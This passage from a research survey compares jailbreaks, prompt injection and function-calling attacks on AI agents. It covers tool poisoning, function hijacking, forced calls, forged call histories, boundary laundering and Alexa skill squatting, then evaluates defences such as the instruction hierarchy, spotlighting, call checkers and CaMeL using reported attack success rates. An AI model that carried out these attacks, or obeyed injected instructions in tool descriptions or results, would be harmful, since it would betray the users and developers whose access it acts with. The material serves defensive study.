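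The search methods also overlap. Hofer and colleagues adapted both GCG and TAP to function results, and function hijacking uses GCG's loss with a function name as the target.

A model that resists an attack in chat may not resist it in a function description. In the experiments, Granite-3.3 ignored orders in the user's message but often followed them in function descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably resisted SMT's story only in chat. The shared token sequence explains why all these attacks are possible, but it does not reliably predict how often each one works.

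### What the interface adds

Forcing the model to call a function is the best candidate for something that prompt attacks didn't already do, because a prompt attack can't change a software setting. Wu and colleagues' attack depended almost entirely on this setting when used on GPT-4o. But models could still write a refusal in the function's argument, so the setting controls the form of the answer more than its content.

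Earlier prompt attacks also rarely target a model's choice of function. A chat model only writes an answer, but a model with functions must choose which one to call, and a wrong choice can help an attacker even if all the text is harmless. Belkhiter and colleagues say that Invariant Labs' tool poisoning targets what a model does after a function call, while their own attack targets the earlier choice of function.

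That boundary is less clear than they suggest, because Invariant Labs also redirected email without the model calling the malicious function. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) even defines tool poisoning as an attack in which the poisoned function never runs, but its description makes the model call a legitimate function with the attacker's arguments. This narrow definition would exclude the poisoned descriptions that Dolcetti's team used to get a malicious function called.

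The attacker can also finish work before the user arrives. Belkhiter and colleagues call their attack "off-line" because it takes place when a server publishes its list of functions. An attacker can also prepare a malicious web page in advance, but unlike a function description, the page affects only the users whose assistants open it. Some test cases in *Same Payload, Different Channel* put the attacker's instruction in a background function that the user never calls directly, to influence calls to another function.

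Finally, a call can have effects outside the conversation. Because the agent acts with the user's access rights, a small deviation from its instructions can expose data or move money. Xu and colleagues call this "authority amplification" and compare it to the confused deputy problem, which they trace to a 1988 paper. Greshake's team had already altered Bing Chat's search queries in 2023, so outside effects are older than most function-calling research, although functions have made them far more common.

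Of these four additions, the forced call and the attack on function choice least resemble earlier prompt attacks. The other two mostly extend indirect prompt injection.

### The three categories side by side

The table describes typical cases.

| | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | Function-calling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | A user or API customer | An outsider who can place text where the application will read it, or a user | An API customer, a user, the author of a function, or anyone whose text a function returns |
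| Who is harmed? | People affected by the harmful output, and the provider whose rules it breaks | The application's user or developer | Any of these, depending on the attacker |
| Which text does the attacker control? | The user's message, and often the whole prompt | The untrusted part of the context | A schema, a function result, the call history, or a request for an action |
| What output do they want? | Something the model should refuse to produce or do | An answer or action that serves the attacker | A particular function, particular arguments, or harmful text in an argument |
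| How do researchers check success? | A judge usually rates the output | A program looks for a string, a call or a changed record | A program checks the call or its effects, but a judge rates harmful text |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Nobody can take back the text, though using it may take further steps | A wrong answer is easy to correct, but a leak is not | It depends on the function |

The columns overlap because they classify attacks by different criteria. *SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. The last column groups attacks by entry point or target, so one attack can belong in all three.

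In the first three rows, the differences within the last column are larger than the differences between columns. In Belkhiter's account, a classic jailbreaker controls the whole prompt, while a function hijacker controls one description and can't see the user's request. But an API customer who attacks through functions can also forge the model's earlier calls. A function-calling attacker can therefore be much weaker or somewhat stronger than an ordinary jailbreaker.

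How to check whether an attack succeeded depends on the model's output. Dolcetti and colleagues gave their malicious function a required parameter partly to make successful attacks easy to detect. Harmful text has no such simple test, whether it appears in chat or in a function argument.

Whether anyone can undo the harm depends more on the function and the data than on the type of attack. An unwanted calendar entry is easy to delete, and a backup may restore a deleted database table, but a payment is much harder to recover. In Slack AI, a link in an ordinary text answer could leak a secret just as permanently as a call to an email function. The main difference is that a person can read a chat answer before acting on it, while an agent may act before anyone can check.

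### Three borderline cases

An API client can write both the schemas and the call history, as in SMT. Such an attack is a jailbreak under Willison's definition, and *SoK* classifies it the same way if there are no developer or user instructions to override. Under OWASP's broader definition, it is both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

The case becomes less clear if the provider adds its own instructions to the context. *SoK* gives a provider's system prompt full trust and function schemas high trust, except for MCP descriptions. Liu and colleagues, who designed SMT, take the provider's perspective and treat every schema, function result and past call from a client as untrusted. Both positions are reasonable, since a developer has good reason to trust schemas they wrote themselves, but the provider doesn't know the developer. Under Liu's boundary, SMT could count as an injection against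 the provider's instructions. Calling it a jailbreak is still more informative, because the attacker wants harmful text and doesn't deceive any other user.

In the second case, a user asks an agent to do something harmful, as in the AgentHarm tasks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) limits the term "prompt injection" to instructions from external sources, including web pages, files and function descriptions, so it would not count this as injection. The same definition would exclude Goodside's original examples if the attacker typed the text directly.

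Under Willison's definition and *SoK*'s, how a request is classified depends on which barrier it gets past. If the model's safety training should have stopped the action, the request is a jailbreak. If the user talks a company's assistant into opening a record that only the company's rules protect, it is a direct injection. *SoK* gives a similar example, in which an attacker forces a support bot to recommend a competitor. Both the jailbreak and the direct injection are also function-calling attacks, because the user wants the call. If the user asks plainly and the model agrees, "attack" overstates what happened, but the outcome still counts as a jailbreak if the model should have refused.

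*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. The first gets the attacker's instructions into the context, and the second gets past a barrier that would otherwise block the behaviour. The user in this case can already write to the model, so only the second step is difficult. Both steps can also occur in one message. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,405 publicly circulating jailbreaks that identified "prompt injection" and "privilege escalation" as separate strategies within a single prompt.

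The third case, Belkhiter's optimised string in a function description, is an injection under *SoK*'s definition, which requires only that the attacker's text override the application's or user's instructions. The string overrides the user's request, and *SoK* explicitly includes strings without meaning. It is also an injection under Willison's definition, because it is untrusted text that an application has joined to a trusted prompt. A definition that requires instructions seems to exclude it, because it contains no instruction that a person could read.

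A function-calling attack is a jailbreak only if the chosen function does something the model should refuse. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* accepts that a GCG attack might be an obfuscation attack, a jailbreak or an injection, and records the method and its output separately. This seems sensible because "GCG" describes how someone found the string, not what it does.

A false description can be harder to classify than gibberish. Belkhiter's team added a function whose description seemed to fit the user's request perfectly. The description gave no order, and the model tried to do what the user had asked. *SoK*'s definition would probably exclude this attack, even though the function's code could be malicious.

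### How surveys classify function-calling attacks

Belkhiter and colleagues compare their attack with five others in a table. The table separates prompt injection from "adversarial perturbation", and attacks through the user's prompt from attacks through "Tool Args". It also groups attacks by aim: harmful behaviour, disrupting a call or hijacking a call. Only their own attack appears under hijacking.

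The paper's table makes function hijacking look more isolated than it is by omitting the most closely related attacks, tool poisoning and preference manipulation, both of which the paper discusses. The table also has no column for function results, where InjecAgent and AgentDojo put the attacker's text. It labels Wu's attack an adversarial perturbation, which is an odd term for a schema written in ordinary language.

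Surveys that sort attacks by route have similar trouble with function descriptions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, reviews 37 papers on injection attacks and excludes papers on jailbreaking agents. It counts 17 papers on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection, and finds that 30 of the 37 attacks aim to change what the system does or concludes. Fourteen of the papers study optimised strings. The survey divides an agent's input into system and user prompts, function results, and data from retrieval databases or training, but none of these three types clearly includes function descriptions.

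*Talk is (Not) Cheap* has a taxonomy in which attacks through function descriptions fit under prompt injection. It divides prompt injection into 47 narrow categories, 19 of which concern agents and tools, including attacks through MCP servers. It puts the abuse of function permissions in a separate group, and attacks that control the model's decoding in another. A jailbreak that used a strict schema to dictate part of a function argument could fit in more than one of these groups.

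Xu and colleagues sort attacks by their source. They class jailbreaking and prompt injection as "exogenous" threats, which outsiders direct at the agent. Function-calling failures are "interaction" threats, which arise from feedback between the agent and its surroundings. They count Wu's jailbreak as an interaction threat, although one forced call can produce the harmful text without feedback. They list Imprompter, which disguised an instruction as gibberish, as a prompt injection, but discuss it again as a function-calling failure.

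Classification can also affect how serious a threat appears. The MCP threat model that classifies tool poisoning as a form of prompt injection gives prompt injection the maximum severity score of 50, but gives an advanced kind of tool poisoning only 21.5. This is partly because its method awards points for ease of discovery, and the advanced poisoning received none. A user with a poisoned server might reasonably consider an attack worse if it is hard to discover.

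*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) avoids some of these problems by describing each injection along nine dimensions, including whether the text appears in a trusted place, whether an average person would recognise it as an injection, whether it waits for some condition, and whether it preserves the user's original task. A single label such as "tool poisoning" would hide the difference between function hijacking and SEAL. Both use function descriptions, but hijacking can act on the first call, while SEAL waits for corrupted or contradictory text.

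### Skill squatting on voice assistants

Attackers could influence which program an assistant chose before language models could call functions. Amazon's Alexa runs third-party programs called skills, which users open by saying their names. *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella et al., 2018) showed that an attacker could register a skill under a name that Alexa was likely to hear by mistake.

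1. They took recordings of 188 words by 60 American speakers and sent each one to Alexa 50 times.
2. They looked for words that Alexa got wrong more than half the time, with one particular wrong word making up more than half of the errors. There were 24.
3. For each pair of confusable words, they built two skills, one with each name. "Coal" and "Call" were one pair.
4. They asked for the first skill and checked whether Alexa opened the second.

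To test the attack on new voices, they chose the words using half of the speakers and tried the skills with the other half. This gave 27 pairs, and the attack worked at least once for 25 of them. A single success is weak evidence, because they tested every pair with many speakers and repeated each request five times. The success rate was 100% for "Coal" but only 3.1% for "Main", which Alexa sometimes heard as "Maine".

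Kumar's team never put the skills in the public store. For *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018) published four skills there that imitated a popular one for sleep sounds. In a month, more than 2,699 people opened them and gave 21,308 commands, including some that made sense only for the original skill.

Alexa and Google Assistant chose between skills with similar names by picking the longest name that matched the command. An attacker could exploit this rule by naming a skill "Capital One Please", which would take over a polite request for Capital One's skill. This attack resembles preference manipulation.

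Attacks through voice-assistant skills closely resemble function-calling attacks in other ways too. The attacker publishes a skill in advance, without seeing the user's request, and succeeds if the assistant picks the wrong skill. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* that developers could publish under a well-known company's name and could change the code on their own server after Amazon had approved a skill, much like an MCP rug pull.

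But unlike a poisoned tool description, a squatted skill's name contains no instructions for the assistant and can't change how Alexa uses a different skill. Zhang and colleagues did find that a malicious skill could pretend to close or hand over to another skill and then keep listening, but the user had to open the malicious skill first.

Prompt attacks are still the main precedent for tool poisoning, injection through function results and jailbreaks through arguments, and they supplied the search method for function hijacking. Skill squatting is a closer precedent for the idea of hijacking the choice of skill or function, and Belkhiter and colleagues acknowledge that it anticipated attacks on language models. *SkillFence* (2022), a defence for Alexa users, attributes such attacks to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the assistant does. That describes function hijacking better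 than "instructions in untrusted text" does.

Skill squatting resembles an older attack, typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelt web address and waits for people to mistype the real one. Kumar and colleagues point out that typosquatting needs a mistake by the user, while skill squatting exploits a mistake by the assistant. Function hijacking differs from both because the attacker's text causes the mistake.

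Skill squatting also shows that a feasible attack is not necessarily a common one. Kumar and colleagues found 381 pairs of confusable skills already in Amazon's store, but no clear evidence that anyone had created them to deceive users. Lentzsch and colleagues later examined 90,194 skills and found no substantial malicious squatting. Some developers had squatted on their own skills so that Alexa would open the right one even when it misheard the name.

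## Which defences carry over to function calls?

Attacks on function calling often arrive outside the user's message, so a defence built for chat may never examine the text that carries them. Some defences rely on a model or filter to recognise an attack. Others train the model to give less weight to text from less trusted sources. A third group assumes the model will sometimes be deceived and limits what it can do when that happens.

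### Refusals, filters and warnings

Developers first protected chat models by training them to refuse, filtering their input and output, and adding warnings to the prompt. All three must cover more text once a model can call functions.

| Defence | What it now has to cover | What it misses if it covers only the user's message and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Calls and their arguments | A harmful call with a polite refusal beside it |
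| Input filter | Schemas, function results and the history of calls | Poisoned descriptions, malicious emails and forged calls |
| Output filter | Arguments, before the program executes the call | Harmful text or private data in an argument |
| Warning in the prompt | Every place where outside text can appear | Attacks from places the warning doesn't mention |

Refusal training only partly carries over to function calls, as the experiments on refusals and calls showed. Some of a public chatbot's protection may also come from its system prompt. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. An API customer who attacks through functions writes the system prompt and can leave such instructions out.

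Filters carry over more easily, but a guard that read only the user's message caught none of the poisoned descriptions in tests by Dolcetti and colleagues. *ToolFence* (2026) describes PromptArmor, a filter that works on outside data instead. It uses an ordinary language model to read the data before the agent does and remove anything that looks like an injected instruction.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing defences on AgentDojo, where the attack is in a function result, and on a set of language tasks where it is in the user's message. The table gives the results for an attack that poses as an important message.

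| Defence | ASR, attack in a function result | ASR, attack in the user's message | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 96% | 85% |
| General warning in the instructions | 47% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Reminder about instructions in outside text | 22% | 54% | 77.5% |
| User's request repeated after the outside text | 18% | 93% | 90% |
| Trained detector (DeBERTa) | 4% | 86% | 40% |
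| Outside text marked (spotlighting) | 0.3% | 6% | 62.5% |

The two ASR columns come from different benchmarks, so only rates within the same column can be compared. The general warning made no real difference to attacks in function results. Repeating the user's request helped considerably against these attacks but hardly at all when the attack was in the user's message, perhaps because the repeated text then contained the attack. The completion rates are all multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a sample of only 40 tasks, so small differences in that column mean little.

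The detector stopped most attacks in function results, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks. Another detector, DataSentinel, kept the success rate of attacks in the user's message below 4%, but the agent also completed the original task in less than 4% of cases, because a detection ends the run. If an email assistant worked this way, anyone could stop it from summarising the day's mail by sending one message that sets off the detector.

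Prompts that ask the model itself to check for harm, such as FCGuard and the note that Wu and colleagues added to descriptions, also had very uneven effects.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is meant to remove the need to recognise each attack. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argue that models are vulnerable because they often treat text from a developer and text from a stranger as equally important. Their opening example is an email assistant that reads a message about a meeting and obeys an order in it to forward the whole inbox.

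Wallace and colleagues give system messages the highest rank, user messages the next, and function results the lowest. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but should refuse to sell a car for a dollar. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to tell such requests apart using artificial examples.

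1. For instructions that fit, they took a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.
2. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked one. Where that was impossible, they trained it to refuse.
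3. For function results, they trained a second model to write injections into search results, rewarding it when it confused the first. The first model then learned to give its original answer despite the injection.

The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved resistance by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the training had left out, including jailbreaks and injections through functions other than web browsing. Writing the same priorities into a system message worked much less well. But the trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were made to look like attacks.

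Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and injections against GPT-4o mini did later succeed. Function calling also exposes some narrower problems.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes a model trained to ignore every instruction in a function result. This training rules out tasks in which the user wants those instructions followed, such as doing what a colleague asks in their latest email. The paper lists this as something to refine.

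Function descriptions present the opposite problem. In the paper's typical application, the system message also lists the model's functions. A poisoned description there would have the highest rank, so training a model to respect the hierarchy could make tool poisoning more effective. I know of no experiment that measures this, but Liu and colleagues suspected a similar cause when they found schemas in the system part of Qwen's context.

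The hierarchy also needs correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that when the software around a model labels text as privileged, the model's training makes that text more influential. A mistake in ordinary application code can therefore give untrusted text more influence over the model. Even correct labels may not be enough, because in the role-confusion experiments, how models treated text depended partly on its style.

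More ranks in the instruction hierarchy might help with descriptions from outside servers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to follow a five-level hierarchy, whereas earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels. The training penalty also increases with the severity of the violation, so a function result that overrides the platform's safety rules is penalised more than a conflict between two low ranks.

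A simpler approach is to separate instructions from data completely. Wallace and colleagues contrast their work with StruQ, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that trains a model to ignore all instructions in the data it receives. This rule suits translation or summarising, where nothing in the text should change the task, but it is too strict for context-dependent tasks.

Spotlighting, which marks outside text, needs no training. The application puts markers around the text or encodes it, and tells the model what the markers mean. Spotlighting had the lowest attack rates of the older defences in the table, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, possibly because the changed text was harder to read. Like the hierarchy, spotlighting depends on the model treating the sources differently.

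### Why SQL's remedy doesn't transfer

A database parses the command in a parameterised SQL query before it fills in the visitor's text, so it doesn't have to detect attacks or identify who wrote the text.

Training a model to rank sources only loosely resembles using parameterised queries. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against comparing the two attacks. David C, who wrote it, says that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He describes detection, training and marking as attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

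His argument shows why current models can't give the same guarantee, but it doesn't set a lower limit on how often attacks succeed. Training could still make that rate very small, though even a small rate is enough for an attacker who can send many emails.

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real powers that an outsider may always be able to mislead. He advises developers to first ask what would happen if an attacker could use the model's functions directly. If that outcome is unacceptable and nothing outside the model prevents it, a language model may be the wrong tool. He is also sceptical of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether, and of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

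Function calls give defenders one advantage, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and early versions may cause calls that fail. David C therefore recommends that developers log calls and investigate failures, which might reveal an attack before it works.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The simplest limit is to take functions away. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the user has no right to send messages from the user's account, so the assistant should lose the sending function once it has read the stranger's email. It could still write a summary.

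Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that generalises this idea. The paper's designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks in order to improve security on the tasks it can still do.

Other systems keep the function but control its use. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that treats every call as a proposal that the surrounding application must authorise. It applies a permission mode, asks the user to confirm some actions and records what happened. The paper lists tool poisoning as a threat and recommends countering it by checking where a function came from and letting the user review what it can do. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety.

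Asking users to confirm function calls is a weaker defence than it looks. Users who approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests, and some of the attacks described earlier gave users false or incomplete information. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Confirmation works best for rare actions with serious consequences, and only if the confirmation window shows the complete arguments.

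A program can also check calls without human approval. GAP's runtime rules checked them against fixed conditions, which reduced leaks but not the number of forbidden calls the model attempted. Ying and colleagues' proposed defence, AgentVisor, uses a second language model to make three checks on each call.

1. Is the function suitable for this assistant? Sending mail is, but deleting a database is not.
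2. Does the call serve the user's request? Forwarding mail does not serve a request to summarise it.
3. Do the arguments match what the user asked for? A note intended for Dana should not go to someone else.

The checking model reads only the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history, not the emails. If a check fails, the model returns the reason to the agent, which can try once more. Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65%, with performance on harmless tasks only 1.45% lower than without a defence.

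The tests used only fixed, handwritten attacks. The design may also have a gap, because the history includes earlier arguments and short summaries of function results. If an email falsely claims that Dana has a new address, that address could enter the history and then appear to match.

### CaMeL and the note to Dana

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, makes the separation with ordinary software. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposes splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the task and can call functions but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that can't call anything.

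Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Dana's address in today's mail and send her a note about Thursday. Going by Willison's (2025) account in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the function descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the mail, gets Dana's address from it and sends her the note.
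2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the mail. It stores the text in a variable and attaches labels that record its source and who may read it. The privileged model doesn't see the text.
3. The program passes the mail to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. If the mail contains an order to forward the inbox, this model has no function with which to obey.
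4. The interpreter stores the answer and labels it as derived from the mail, and therefore untrusted.
5. Before it sends the note, the interpreter applies a security policy. If the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses, the note goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

The first three steps, which were already part of Willison's design, prevent an email from adding a new call. They don't stop an email from supplying a false address for Dana, which the planned call to the sending function would then use. CaMeL's labels and policies address that weakness, and can also stop private details from going to someone who has no right to read them.

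Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the first kind of protection more exactly, and call it control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request, d the function descriptions and v₁, …, vₖ the values that functions return during the task. The privileged model writes a program π from u and d alone, and the calls that actually run are

calls = π(v₁, …, vₖ)

The values can decide which branch of the program runs, if it has branches, but they can't add a call that π doesn't contain.

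CaMeL is the closest thing in function calling to a parameterised query. Its program is the command, and the email supplies a value for it. Parameterised queries don't check whether the values they are given are true, so a database will store a false address. CaMeL without policies has the same limitation and will send mail to a false address.

Under this definition, CaMeL treats the function descriptions d as trusted, and the privileged model reads them before it writes the plan π. A poisoned description from an outside server could therefore influence the plan. With such a server, someone would still have to check the descriptions or rewrite them from the function's code, a method that worked well for Dolcetti and colleagues.

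A fixed plan also works poorly for context-dependent tasks, because the privileged model has to write the calls without reading the text they depend on.

### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", which introduces CaMeL, says that the system effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark but does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the security policies, and may tire of approving exceptions. Tests from 2026 show more clearly how well CaMeL protects against attacks and what its drawbacks are.

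Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent passes work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each model, without CaMeL and with it installed separately on every agent. They set no security policies, so the results measure only the protection that CaMeL's fixed plan provides.

| Model | ASR without CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
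| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL prevented nearly all the attacks that had worked on the two most vulnerable models. The few it did not prevent passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched job applications from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up inside that request. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned an extra email to the attacker.

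Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't protect the whole system if any function returns untrusted data, because a user can always make a request that leads one agent to put such data into its instructions to another. They propose sending instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction derived from a function result. No attack in the test succeeded against this defence.

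False data is harder to stop than extra function calls. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested CaMeL against attacks that corrupt the values an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL but no policies, and 23.1% with its normal policies. The quarantined model had no functions to call, but the attacks still caused it to extract the wrong values. A strict mode, which also tracks what the program's choices reveal about a value, reduced the success rate to zero. According to the paper, writing complete policies is much harder in real use than in a benchmark.

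Such tracking is also easy to get wrong. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain how a program can reveal a secret by what it doesn't do. If it changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance isn't low. CaMeL can miss this leak because it labels the variable as secret only when the change happens. They built an alternative whose interpreter has computer-checked proofs about how information can flow. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on this alternative succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

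These protections make agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across their five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle a function's result without having seen it. To get reasonable performance, developers had to add the format of every result to the function descriptions.

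The true loss in completed tasks is probably larger, because those tests used no policies. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Their own system completed about as many tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, which suggests some of the loss is avoidable.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only edit prompts or filter text, according to *ToolFence*, because its programs are longer than ordinary calls. In their survey, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined strong protection, full usefulness and speed. Defences that act when the agent executes a call cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and some of them were secure because they refused complex tasks early.

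### Fixed attacks flatter a defence

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the table above, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. A real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The 12 included warnings, spotlighting and special training, so the problem was not confined to one type of defence.

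Spotlighting's 0.3% and AgentVisor's 0.65% were measured against attacks written without those defences in mind. These tests can rule out defences that fail even against easy attacks, such as the general warning, but they don't show how well a defence would resist a determined attacker who had spent a week on it. Wang and colleagues found the same problem across the literature, where researchers increasingly generate attacks automatically but still test defences mainly with handwritten templates.

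CaMeL has an advantage here because its main protection doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. An email can't give the quarantined model a function to call, however it is written. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar design called DRIFT on fixed and automatically generated attacks, and neither kind succeeded often. An adaptive attacker would more likely look for a missing policy, a false value that the policies accept, or a way round the interpreter's labels.

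Developers have also started to automate the search for attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained a model to find new attacks so that it could fix weaknesses before release.

### What developers reported in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now often include success rates for prompt injection attacks. These rates depend at least as much on the test conditions as on the model.

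| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |
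| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for the two later models. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems for safety.

The same model withstood 200 attempts in one setting but was vulnerable to most attackers in another. If attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would have been about 98%. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

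Adding safeguards around a model can reduce the success of attacks more than switching to a newer model does. In browser tests by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Without the improved safeguards, its success rate was 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. With them, the rates fell to 1.9% and 1.4%. Anthropic built the attacker itself, and outsiders might find approaches that it missed.

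*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's most recent figures. It reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so almost 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's because the tests differ.

Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison of models, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% of cases against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A developer who uses an open model may therefore need much stronger protection around it.

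Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for jailbreaking, which none of these figures measures. The index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. It also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything. Because models behave so differently in chat and in function calls, a refusal score also needs a matching test with functions.

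### Which defences help against both?

Which defences carry over depends partly on who runs the program that executes the calls. In the email assistant, the developer runs it and can check arguments, remove functions or install CaMeL. When an API customer jailbreaks a model through invented functions, the customer runs the program and has no reason to check anything, so only the model's provider can defend against the attack.

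| Defence | Prompt attacks | Injection through function results | Poisoned descriptions | Jailbreaks by API customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps against jailbreaks | Helps if the call is plainly harmful | Helps if the call is plainly harmful | Helps if training covers arguments |
| Filters | Help | Help if they read results | Help if they read descriptions | Help if the provider reads schemas, arguments and history |
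| Instruction hierarchy | Helps | Helps | May rank the attack as trusted | Helps only if the provider's rules outrank the customer's |
| Checks on each call | No call to check | Help | Help if the resulting call looks wrong | The customer can leave them out |
| CaMeL | No call to control | Helps, and policies can catch false data | Trusts the description | The customer can leave it out |

Refusal training, filters and the instruction hierarchy can help against both prompt and function-calling attacks, but they rely on a model's judgement and have the worst record against adaptive attackers. Checks on calls and designs like CaMeL apply only to function calling, where they can prevent an action even after an attack has changed the model's output. They can't stop an email from causing a false statement in the summary the user reads.
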